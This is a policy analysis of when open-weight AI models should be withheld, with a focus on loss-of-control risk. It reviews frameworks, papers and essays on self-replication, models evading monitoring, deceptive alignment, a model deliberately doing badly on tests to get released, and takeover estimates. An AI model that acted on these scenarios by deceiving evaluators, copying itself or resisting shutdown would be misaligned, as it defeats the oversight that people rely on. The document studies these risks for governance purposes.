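- *Threat source* is whatever could set off the harm. It includes attackers, but also human error, faults in a system and a misaligned model. The attackers range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's.
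- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do. For an open-weight model, the relevant level is what a well-resourced downloader could get out of it by fine-tuning.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA make a society more resilient to biological attacks, for instance. Open weights can increase resilience too, because defenders can adapt the models and run them on their own computers.

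The first three dimensions determine how much danger the release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. Tse and colleagues recommend making one overall judgement instead of setting a separate test for each dimension.

The approach correctly recognises that the same model could be safe to publish after defenders have prepared but not before. But the framework refers only to "the receiving society", which leaves it unclear whose resilience should count. A developer in a country that screens every DNA order would also be releasing the model to people in countries that screen none. The safest standard would be the resilience of the least prepared society that the model could seriously harm.

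The lack of numbers is also a problem because two developers could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether society is resilient enough. The one with more to gain from a release might well take the more optimistic view.

### Crossing the misuse threshold sooner

The framework's clearest rule is that an open-weight model crosses a misuse threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one. Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 100 on their ability to plan a cyberattack, and treats 70 as too dangerous for a closed model. A closed model that scores 60 might be acceptable because the developer filters requests and bans suspicious users. An open-weight model with the same score has neither protection, and many more people can modify it, so the developer might set its threshold at 50. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the open-weight threshold should be.

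This rule needs care when a developer also tests a maliciously fine-tuned version. If an open-weight model scores 45 as released and 65 after fine-tuning, comparing 65 with a threshold of 50 would partly count the same danger twice, because one reason for the lower threshold is that people can modify the model. Tse and colleagues avoid this by defining the lower threshold for the model as released, but they also want assessors to judge capability by what fine-tuning can extract. A developer would have to decide before seeing the scores which comparison to use.

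Under the framework, the amount of scrutiny depends on how an open-weight model compares with the best closed models. If it is ahead, the developer should carry out the most intensive testing, commission an outside audit and keep monitoring after release. If it is level, standard tests are enough, and if it is well behind, it needs only a lighter check. This makes sense for marginal risk, but if the best closed models are very dangerous, an open-weight model could be well behind them and still be dangerous. As a partial safeguard, developers should periodically review whether successive releases have changed the right threshold.

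### Green, yellow and red zones

The assessment ends by placing the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take further measures | Use a staged or restricted release, such as access for vetted researchers or through an API |
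| Red | The model crosses a red line in a specific domain | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. Framework 2.0 manages yellow-zone risks by checking users' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy it. These measures all require the developer to control access, so for open-weight models the yellow-zone measures are mostly ways to provide access without publishing the weights yet.

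Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of this approach. They do not say which zone the model was in when Z.ai published the full weights. The table seems to imply green, which would require even maliciously fine-tuned versions of the model to pose a broadly acceptable risk. A green rating would be hard to defend given what Anthropic later found about the model's hacking ability and weak safeguards. Z.ai helped write these rules after the release, so the example shows how a staged release can work but not that the rules would restrain a developer that wanted to publish.

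If a model's weights are already public when it is found to belong in the red zone, the framework can only recommend responses by hosting platforms and others in the wider ecosystem, so it is important to know which red lines the assessment covers.

### Why loss of control is left out

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They exclude systemic risks for the same reason, and promise to add both if evidence appears.

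This is a better explanation than many assessments offer, and it is fair to ask for evidence before adding requirements that could delay useful models. But developers cannot recall weights, so evidence found in 2028 that open release contributes to loss of control would come too late for models published in 2027. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma": early precautions may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave people unprotected.

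For misuse, by contrast, Tse and colleagues ask developers to imitate a capable attacker and estimate the worst case, even if nobody has yet carried out the attack. They could have asked developers to do the same for autonomy, for example by fine-tuning a model to copy itself and resist shutdown in a sealed test environment. They do not explain why worst-case testing is enough to address misuse, while addressing autonomy has to wait for substantial evidence.

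Other parts of the framework also fit awkwardly with the exclusion. It lists a misaligned model as one threat source and claims that open weights widen the set of threat sources in every category. Its explanation mentions attackers, unpredictable behaviour from community fine-tuning, and failures in varied settings, but gives no example of misalignment. Taken literally, though, the claim means that openness adds to the danger from misaligned models.

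The governance section discusses deceptive alignment, in which a model forms a harmful intention in its internal reasoning but still gives compliant answers. Tse and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their monitors inspect the whole reasoning process or only the final answer. This is a sensible precaution against a model that might escape oversight, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a monitor.

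These passages in the framework already describe several ways in which openness could affect the risk of loss of control, so leaving the whole subject out of risk identification seems too sweeping. They don't prove that open release makes loss of control more likely. Openness might also reduce the risk, for instance by letting more researchers look for hidden goals.

### The red lines in Framework 2.0

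Tse and colleagues adopt the thresholds in Framework 2.0, called red and yellow lines, instead of writing new ones for open-weight models. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. The domains with red lines include loss of control, hacking, biological threats and large-scale manipulation.

A footnote to the red zone confirms that this is deliberate, since it lists loss of control among the domains whose red lines lead a developer to suspend release. A developer following the rules would therefore have to withhold a model because of a kind of risk that the same rules leave out of risk identification.

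Earlier work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggests what such lines are meant to catch. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication, among other risks. The February 2026 version predates Framework 2.0, so its tests provide background to the later lines but may not match them exactly.

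A red line is an outcome, so a developer cannot wait for it to happen before deciding whether to release a model. For self-replication, the outcome might be copies of a model spreading across the internet faster than people can remove them. A tester would see a smaller event, such as a model copying itself to a second server in a laboratory. This could be an early warning, but the tester would still have to judge whether the model could find money, avoid detection and keep the copies running outside the laboratory.

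### Whether the two positions fit together

The exclusion and the red line are compatible. The exclusion compares open release with closed release, whereas the red line concerns how dangerous a model is in itself. There might be no evidence that open release carries a greater risk of loss of control than closed release, but a model that crosses a loss-of-control red line could still be too dangerous to release in any form.

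On this reading, openness lowers the misuse threshold but not the loss-of-control threshold. To extend the earlier example, suppose the misuse threshold is 70 for closed models and 50 for open ones, and the loss-of-control threshold is 80 for both on a separate autonomy test. A developer removes hacking and weapons material from the training data but trains the model to run long office projects without help. The model scores 45 for misuse and 85 for autonomy. Only the loss-of-control threshold would stop the developer from publishing the weights.

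This is probably the most charitable interpretation, but the wording does not fully support it. Right after adopting the lines for all the domains, Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models need a different margin of safety because most safeguards at the point of use disappear. They do not limit this claim to misuse. If it also applies to loss of control, openness affects that threshold, and the reason for excluding it becomes much weaker.

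The interpretation also works less well for yellow lines than for red ones. Suppose a model copies itself to another server during a test but fails to keep the copy running. The developer can keep a closed model in limited use, take away its access to cloud accounts, inspect its actions and shut it down if it improves, but can do none of this for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. The same early warning is therefore more serious for an open-weight model, even if nobody has shown that open release has caused a loss of control.

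A practical problem arises even earlier, at risk identification, which is supposed to tell the developer what to investigate. The framework's examples of malicious fine-tuning concern biology and hacking, so a developer who used the open-weight rules alone might never run an autonomy test and would then not discover that the model had crossed a red line. Using Framework 2.0 alongside them should prevent this. But the open-weight rules do not specify whether the loss-of-control tests should also cover maliciously fine-tuned versions, which are the ones a developer will be least able to control.

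Tse and colleagues could remove most of the conflict without claiming that open release makes loss of control more likely. They could require developers to run autonomy tests on both the original and fine-tuned models, and to keep the weights private if either version crosses a yellow line. A developer could reasonably read the current rules as requiring this, but could also read the exclusion as permission to publish a model that had copied itself in a test without crossing a red line.

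## Analyses that would withhold weights because of autonomy

Concordia AI and Z.ai set a red line for loss of control but left it out of the risks that a developer should look for. Other analyses treat a model's autonomy as a reason to keep its weights private. Some mention it only in passing while arguing about misuse, and others make it their main argument. They also differ on what finding should stop a release, who should decide, and what would have to change before a developer could publish the weights.

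### Release tiers designed for misuse

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a scheme that could cover risks from autonomy, although they designed it to address misuse. The more convincingly developers can show that a model is safe to share, the more openly they may share it. Most models would remain free for anyone to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the people who use its medical data. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

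Under the proposal, a credible threat of misuse, such as help with creating a pathogen or automating a cyberattack, triggers a stricter tier. The proposal also cites accidents as a risk, because well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and standard tests often miss the change. This could contribute to a loss of control, but the proposal presents it as unintended misuse.

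Under a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would test their models against these thresholds, and governments would enforce them. A developer could open a model further once it had better safeguards, such as watermarks, ways of tracing copies, or training that resists tampering. The Centre also wants countries to prepare for harm that these measures fail to prevent, for example with incident reporting and regular drills.

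Özcan writes in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that unless standards improve substantially, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". Some evidence for this comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked the models released from 2025 to April 2026 against them. Only one of the 37 model families met all four, and most met none.

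Kapoor and colleagues' method places the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold weights, and the plan reverses this. The reversal would affect assessments of autonomy more than assessments of misuse, because assessors can compare a model's help with hacking to the help existing tools give, but they have no accepted way to show that a model could not escape control. If they added loss of control to the list of risks and still demanded proof of safety, they might block the release of every highly capable model.

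The middle tiers also protect better against misuse than against risks from autonomy. Checking credentials keeps out criminals, but a respectable researcher can still give an agent too much freedom by mistake. A sandbox is more useful against that risk because its operator can turn the model off.

### Self-proliferation in the GovAI paper

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, do mention models that escape control. The paper, led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is one of the earliest detailed cases for keeping some weights private. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

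1. Some models in the near future could be capable enough to cause extreme harm, such as killing tens of thousands of people.
2. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards or fine-tune it to be more dangerous, and nobody can undo the release.
3. Openness will probably help attackers more than defenders, because flaws in AI models are slow to fix, the fixes are rarely complete, and many users will not install them.
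4. Developers can obtain many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, for example by giving auditors and researchers special access.
5. Developers should therefore not publish some highly capable models, at least initially.

Autonomy is part of the first step, under the name *self-proliferation*, which covers evading monitoring after deployment, gaining money or computing resources without permission, and copying out the model's own weights. Seger and colleagues call these abilities "more speculative" than the other dangers they list, but think they could also lead to extreme harm, particularly if the model is part of critical infrastructure.

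According to a footnote, the paper is mainly about models at ASL-3, the third safety level in the policy Anthropic had just published. A model reached ASL-3 if it showed "low level autonomous capabilities" or if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Either condition was enough, so autonomy alone could place a model among the paper's main concerns, even if the model were useless to criminals.

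The rest of the paper does not develop this possibility. Seger and colleagues divide the risks of open release into malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws. The malicious uses are influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, hacking, and biological and chemical weapons. They list self-proliferation only among the flaws, with bias and vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

The argument is still better than its brevity suggests. People often fail to install updates even for ordinary open-source software, although those updates usually improve it. Safety updates to an AI model often remove a capability, so people who liked the old version have a reason to keep it. Suppose a trading firm runs an agent that restarts itself whenever it crashes, and the model's developer finds that the agent also restarts itself after people shut it down. A corrected model might stay off after an ordinary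 crash too and lose the firm money, so the firm could easily decide to keep the flawed one.

Seger and colleagues could have made all five of their recommendations without considering self-proliferation. The recommendations are to accept that some models are too risky to publish, assess the risks rigorously, consider alternatives to open release, agree on standards for releasing each component of a model, and have governments step in when the stakes are high. The examples of models too risky to publish are those that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, attack critical infrastructure, or manipulate the public very effectively. Under the second recommendation, assessors would consider how someone might modify a model "to facilitate misuse", which would not lead them to test whether the model could sustain itself. The only link to autonomy is that the work cited as an example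 of outside evaluation is also cited on self-proliferation.

In these analyses, developers would decide whether to release the weights, under standards that industry bodies write with open-source communities and others. Governments would enforce these standards through liability, licensing or fines. The public could also have a say, for instance through citizens' assemblies or elected oversight boards. A developer could publish the weights later if society had become more resilient or safety mechanisms had improved.

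This condition for later release is easy to interpret for hacking, where defenders can use the delay to fix vulnerable software. It is less clear what resilience to a self-copying model would involve. Cloud companies could check more carefully who rents their servers, and security teams could learn to recognise AI agents running on stolen machines, but Seger and colleagues do not discuss such measures.

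### The Carnegie statement

Elizabeth Seger, the paper's lead author, signed a broader statement the following year, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024). It followed an April 2024 meeting in Bellagio, Italy, to which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to find out what supporters and critics of open models could agree on. The statement lists seven points of emerging agreement and seventeen open questions.

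Autonomy is more prominent here than in the GovAI paper. The signatories warn that publishing weights could empower criminals and hostile states, and could lead to AI systems acting on their own in ways that neither their developers nor their users intended. They also discuss a gradual loss of human agency as society comes to depend on AI agents, which resembles passive loss of control.

They would restrict release when a model's capabilities pose risks that outpace the available safeguards and benefits. For such models they recommend "precautionary friction", meaning measures like staged release or limited access for outsiders. At the time, they knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have.

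The agreement does not extend to where the threshold should be. Bateman and colleagues write that risks such as persuasion and autonomy remain "quite undertheorized" in the thresholds companies had published. They also describe a wider disagreement about testing. Some hope that better tests will show how close models are to a danger zone. Others expect continued dispute over where the danger zone lies, which would leave decision-makers to rely on simple rules such as the precautionary principle. If these sceptics are right about autonomy, the choice of rule matters more than the test results.

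The statement also does not specify who should make release decisions. It describes them as value judgements, which for-profit companies had mostly made in private, and says only that whoever makes them should be consistent, explain their reasons and consider society's interests.

The statement gives no thresholds, which is not surprising because statements that many people have to sign tend to be vague. Signatories who disagreed about open models were still willing to include unintended autonomous action among the dangers of releasing weights, which is more informative than the lack of thresholds.

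Alan Chan and Markus Anderljung, who also co-wrote the GovAI paper, co-wrote a 2026 paper on measuring how far AI has automated AI research. That subject is closer to loss of control than most of what the GovAI paper discussed in 2023, but the 2026 paper is not about whether to publish weights.

### Loss of control in European rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that a company with a sufficiently powerful model must always assess. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other three risks concern weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation.

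A company that signs the Code must define levels of risk in advance and may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It could therefore have to withhold a model because of loss of control alone, as under Framework 2.0's red lines. It could release the model if it later reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

These rules cover open-weight models too. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

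The Code's main weakness is that it lets each company define its own risk levels, so it does not specify how much autonomy is too much. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but this would be too late for open weights that people had already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code tries to compensate for the difficulty of monitoring open-weight models by encouraging safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the firms that build on them. Warnings could help a firm that wants to keep control of its agents, but they would not stop a user who wants the model to operate outside human control.

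Özcan and colleagues also worry about a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open-weight models face very little. For loss of control, open-weight models should face more scrutiny than closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still intervene after release.

### The argument that nobody has a plan

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an essay from early 2025, makes a much stronger argument. In August 2024, its author visited Constellation, a research centre where many AI safety researchers work. Several researchers there studied how to keep control of AI systems inside companies, and the author asked why they weren't more worried about open models. The most common answer was that closed models would stay ahead, so any danger would show up in a company first and the world would have time to stop the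 release of equally dangerous open models.

The essay is mostly a reply to this position. Its argument has four premises:

1. Someone will eventually run a highly capable open model without any precautions.
2. AI companies might not report early signs of danger, and experts do not agree on what such signs would look like.
3. Even if some companies stopped publishing weights, others might continue, and one highly capable open model is enough to create roughly the same danger as many.
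4. Governments have not committed to banning dangerous open models, and a ban would be very hard to pass and enforce in time.

The author concludes that there is no workable plan for preventing loss of control in open models, and that the danger is at least as severe as with models inside companies.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. The agent was far too weak to do any damage, but at least one person was willing to try. The author expects that somebody will attempt every possible use of AI agents at least once, however destructive.

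Later events have tended to support the doubts about voluntary restraint. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. However, Meta, whose chief executive the essay quotes defending open release, has since added provisions on loss of control to its policies. The index's reviewers thought these and similar efforts by other companies inadequate.

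The fourth premise rests on several practical problems. A ban would have to cover the whole world, because developers could move to a country without one and a single escaped system could harm everyone. Governments would have to pass it before open models caught up. The essay used an estimate from Epoch AI that open models were about a year behind, which already left little time for an international agreement, and most recent estimates put the gap at well under a year. Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave only approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights were on the public internet about a week later.

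Enforcement would probably be even harder. The author points out that governments have tried for decades to suppress pirated films, with little success, and that child sexual abuse material remains available despite severe penalties. Keeping almost everyone from obtaining a dangerous model might require more surveillance than most people would accept unless a catastrophe had already happened.

A ban may be useful without going that far. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for outlawing open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. Most users get such models from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these companies. A ban would push the models underground, where ordinary companies would have little interest in them. The article recommends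 that the US cooperate with countries outside its jurisdiction, particularly China, on risks that include loss of human control.

This answers part of the essay's objection. A ban on hosting would greatly reduce the number of people who run a dangerous model, and so the number of accidents, but it would not stop a determined person with private hardware. How much that matters depends on whether one uncontrolled copy would be enough for a catastrophe, as the author believes, or an escaped system would need many copies.

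### A problem for individual developers

Despite its title, the essay argues for research rather than for withholding any particular model. Its author calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not currently support regulating open AI models. The essay sets no release threshold, names nobody to apply one, and gives no conditions for later release. The author only predicts that within two or three years the world may have to choose between extreme restrictions and the risk of catastrophe.

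Its third premise makes it harder to justify one company withholding weights on its own. If one highly capable open model creates roughly the same danger as many, a company achieves very little by keeping its model private after a rival has published an equally autonomous one. The premise supports a joint rule that binds every developer before anyone publishes such a model, but it also gives later developers an excuse to publish.

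In 2026, the same author published *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a response to an essay about defences against dangerous AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The author objects that nearly all of these defences assume that bad actors cannot get the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, similarly argues that the creator of an open model cannot permanently align it against misuse or loss of control, because anyone can retrain it.

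This is correct, but it does not by itself show that a model is too dangerous to publish. It means a release decision cannot rely on the model's good behaviour. A model that is unable to escape control would still be safe in this respect, even if someone trained it to try.

### Replies to the essay

Readers of *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* raised several objections and supplied the threshold that it lacks.

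One reader, who develops techniques for controlling AI systems inside companies, replied that studying careful developers does not mean assuming that all developers are careful. The reader also thought the world would be better off if the more powerful companies had well-controlled models, even if other people were running uncontrolled ones. The controlled models could defend against attacks and compete with the uncontrolled ones for resources and in research.

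This reply suggests that the world might survive a loss of control in open models, though it offers no way to prevent one. Much depends on how far ahead the defenders are. A company with a lead of a few months and most of the world's computing power could probably find and close many of the weaknesses that an escaped model might exploit. Getting every hospital and water company to install the fixes would be harder. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who works on controlling AI systems, has gone further and argued that concern about loss of control is a reason to keep publishing weights for longer.

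Another reader pointed out that publishing weights does not give anyone the chips to run them. Open weights remove the main obstacle for someone who wants instructions for making a weapon, because that takes very little computing power, but running a million copies of a model still requires a data centre. This matters because an uncontrolled system would probably be much more dangerous in large numbers. However, a model that is good at hacking or earning money might get the computing power itself, and then the limited supply of chips would give less protection.

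A third reader proposed a rule that developers should not publish models that can do AI research in the wild, and said the natural place to stop is before full autonomous replication and adaptation. The reader called this a Schelling point, a choice that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out from the alternatives. Many companies and governments could recognise that a model had become able to copy itself and survive, but they might never agree on whether to limit its research skill to 60 or 70 on some test.

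The proposal depends on a gap, which this reader called a buffer, between a model that can sustain itself and one that could take control from humans. Stopping before full self-replication leaves room for mistakes if the gap is large, but developers would have to stop earlier if there is hardly any gap. The reader thought the gap was large enough but gave no evidence, and did not say who should enforce the rule or when a developer could publish a model that had crossed it.

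The most serious objection to the rule was that people can bring out abilities in a model long after its release. Meta published the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. In February 2025 researchers released a training set of just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning that anyone could use to cheaply turn that model into one that reasons at length before answering. Nobody could have tested for this in July 2024, because the method did not exist.

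The same could happen with autonomy. A developer might fine-tune a model for self-copying in January, find that it still fails all twenty attempts, and publish it. In September someone might release a training set that teaches agents to recover from their mistakes, and after an afternoon of fine-tuning on it, the January model could succeed in twelve of twenty attempts. An open model would then be able to copy itself even though the developer had followed the rule correctly.

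The objector concluded that a threshold should depend on the computing power used for training and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These indicate what a model could learn to do later, as well as what testers can get it to do now. But they are crude, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A strict limit would also keep many harmless models private. The reader who proposed the rule doubted that policymakers would adopt perplexity, and thought it was already too late for a compute limit that would have covered Llama 3.

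A more practical response would be to keep the capability test and add a margin. If new methods typically turn failure into occasional success within a year, a developer could withhold the weights of any model that comes close to succeeding. Nobody yet knows how large the margin should be, and a new training method could improve a model by more than the margin allows.

### Models that governments could no longer stop

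*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the strongest case against releasing highly autonomous models. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but his argument does not depend on the reader sharing that view. He asks what would make it impossible for governments to restrain AI development if they later decided they had to.

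The part of the argument that concerns open weights can be set out in five steps:

1. Governments may one day want to restrain AI development, so it is worth keeping the option even if they do not want to use it now.
2. They could do so mainly by controlling training, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and inspectors can find data centres of that size.
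3. Running the finished model takes only a few chips, and inspectors cannot watch every small group of chips in the world.
4. If people can download a dangerous model, governments may therefore be unable to stop its use, and if the model can also sustain itself, they may be unable to stop the model.
5. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which model will be the first to make restraint impossible.

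Barnett concludes that governments should act early, and should try to prevent anyone from training such models in the first place.

The paper rates three relevant developments as almost impossible to reverse:

| Development | What governments would then have to do |
|---|---|
| A company trains a dangerous model but keeps it private | Monitor how the company uses its chips and watch for theft, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
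| Someone publishes or steals the weights | Monitor even small groups of chips, wherever they are |
| A dangerous model that can copy itself and adapt gets out | Shut down a system that can move to new servers and resist the attempt |

For the last case, Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, including shutting down the global internet and setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. These might still fail because some data centres are shielded.

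The trigger is a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which Barnett defines as one that could directly cause catastrophic harm, could substantially help to develop another model that would, or could be modified to do either. This definition is well suited to open weights because it covers what other people could turn a model into. It also covers the kind of hidden ability described in the objection about Llama 3.

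But the definition is so broad that it is hard to apply. AI systems already help with AI research, and the definition does not specify how much help is substantial. Barnett assumes that existing systems fall below the threshold and would let people keep running them. Someone could accept the definition and still dispute that assumption, since nobody can list all the ways a model might be modified. Barnett acknowledges that it is hard to translate test results into a level of risk, and harder still to set clear red lines.

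The paper recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip production in few places, developing ways to monitor how chips are used, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and pursuing diplomacy between the United States and China. It does not propose a test for releasing weights. Reporting is the most relevant recommendation to open weights because it could alert a government to a dangerous model before anyone publishes it. Governments would make the decision and would have to verify that rival countries were following the same rules.

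Barnett gives no condition for later release, and few conditions would satisfy the argument. Staged release would not help much, because once even a small group has the weights, it is extremely difficult to confirm that nobody has copied them further. A developer would probably have to show that the model would not be catastrophically dangerous even after modification, which may be impossible for a very capable model.

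The first premise is the most open to dispute. An option is valuable only if someone might use it and it would work. People who think governments will never agree to restrain AI, or that too many chips are already beyond governments' reach, would see less reason to protect the option by withholding weights. So would people who fear that governments would abuse the power to decide which models people may run. Barnett's answer to the doubt about chips is that, although they are spreading, most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

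Barnett also does not treat the ability to self-replicate as sufficient grounds for concern, because some models that can copy themselves might spread widely but remain too weak to do much harm. The rule of stopping before full self-replication would therefore lead to different decisions than Barnett's definition. Suppose one model can keep itself running on rented servers but is poor at everything else, while another cannot keep itself running for a day without human help but can do most of the work of an AI research team. The self-replication rule would block the release of only the first model, while Barnett's definition would block the second and might allow the first. Allowing the second is a serious problem for the self-replication rule, because the reader who proposed it mainly wanted to prevent AI research in the wild.

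## The argument that loss-of-control risk favours releasing weights for longer

Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, agrees with Barnett that some highly autonomous models should stay private. But he thinks people who worry about losing control of AI have a reason to tolerate open releases of less autonomous models, even ones that could help amateurs make biological weapons. Many assessments that consider only misuse would recommend withholding such models, so for Greenblatt, including loss of control raises the capability level at which weights should be withheld.

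### Trading deaths now against a larger risk later

The post responded to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies to reach the same level soon, and asked whether it would be bad if someone published the weights of a model like that. His answer goes roughly as follows:

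1. Open models at this level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world that had only well-protected closed ones. This is an average over possible outcomes. In most years nobody might die, and in a rare year millions might.
2. Those deaths would make release harmful if nothing else were at stake. At $1 million to $10 million per life, they cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that openness brings economic benefits that large.
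3. Later AI systems, able to do all human intellectual work, are far more dangerous. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, through takeover and other causes.
4. Open weights reduce this later danger, because they help safety researchers outside the AI companies and make society more aware of what AI can do.
5. The reduction is probably worth more than the deaths.

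The second step means that Greenblatt would oppose these releases if he considered only misuse. He does not fully defend the fifth step, which he says depends on "tricky quantitative questions" about the value of the extra research and awareness.

### Where Greenblatt would stop

He does not endorse releasing these models. He calls it paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and would not campaign for it. But he thinks that people worried about takeover should not campaign against release, because open models are popular and the fight would lose them political support. He would rather press companies to keep their existing promises, test honestly, and remove virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. He also wants firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

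Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave similar political advice in August 2026 for a different reason. He expects governments to act after the first serious attack that uses an open model, but thinks an AI takeover might come without warning, so he advises campaigners to save their effort for preventing takeover. He admits that this sounds callous. Alexander is neutral about open weights and does not claim that they make takeover less likely, so he supports only part of Greenblatt's position.

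Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful once models either significantly accelerate AI research or can replicate and adapt autonomously. The first threshold is perhaps a 1.5 times speed-up in algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same computing power. Eighteen months of such improvements would then take a year. He is less sure whether open weights would become harmful once models can speed up research into new biological weapons. He would also object to a release that revealed important training methods rival developers did not already know.

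The post gives little reasoning for the first two thresholds, but they fit the rest of the argument. A model that speeds up AI research would give every developer, including careless ones, a faster route to the systems he fears most. A model that can replicate no longer needs a person to keep it running. Applying the thresholds requires tests that can detect these abilities. One reader worried mainly that a dangerous model could deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, get released, and then spread by itself.

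Greenblatt thought large companies and governments were somewhat unlikely to want to publish models this capable, so campaigners mostly needn't worry about it. That is less reassuring after Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. It acknowledges that open weights carry real risks and warns against "premature restrictions", but names no level of capability at which a developer should stop releasing weights.

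### Checking the 100,000 deaths

Greenblatt says that COVID killed around 30 million people and that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean around 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more". Pandemics worse than COVID could make up the difference, since he stresses that a few extreme events account for much of the expected harm, but he does not show this calculation.

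Other estimates are mostly lower. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled attacks by individuals and very small groups. He supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. If AI also helped attackers find new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000. The ranges are very wide (1,200 to 305,000 around the 14,000 figure), so they do not rule out Greenblatt's number. Righetti also leaves out states and larger groups.

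The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team. The increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 100,000 expected deaths a year only if the average epidemic of this kind killed about 8 million people.

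The same survey partly supports Greenblatt's assumption that closed models can be made much safer. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza, the experts put the risk at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept the weights private and blocked jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen orders. But some of that fall comes from the screening, which would also reduce the risk from open models.

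Experts may also overestimate how much AI helps beginners. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a laboratory trial in which 5.2% of novices with access to language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. The trial provides little evidence about more capable models, but it is a reason to treat the higher estimates with caution.

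The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year looks high but not absurd. One reader of Greenblatt's post adjusted epidemic deaths since 1900 for today's population and got an average of 2.36 million a year, which another 100,000 would raise by about 4%.

### How small an effect would offset the deaths

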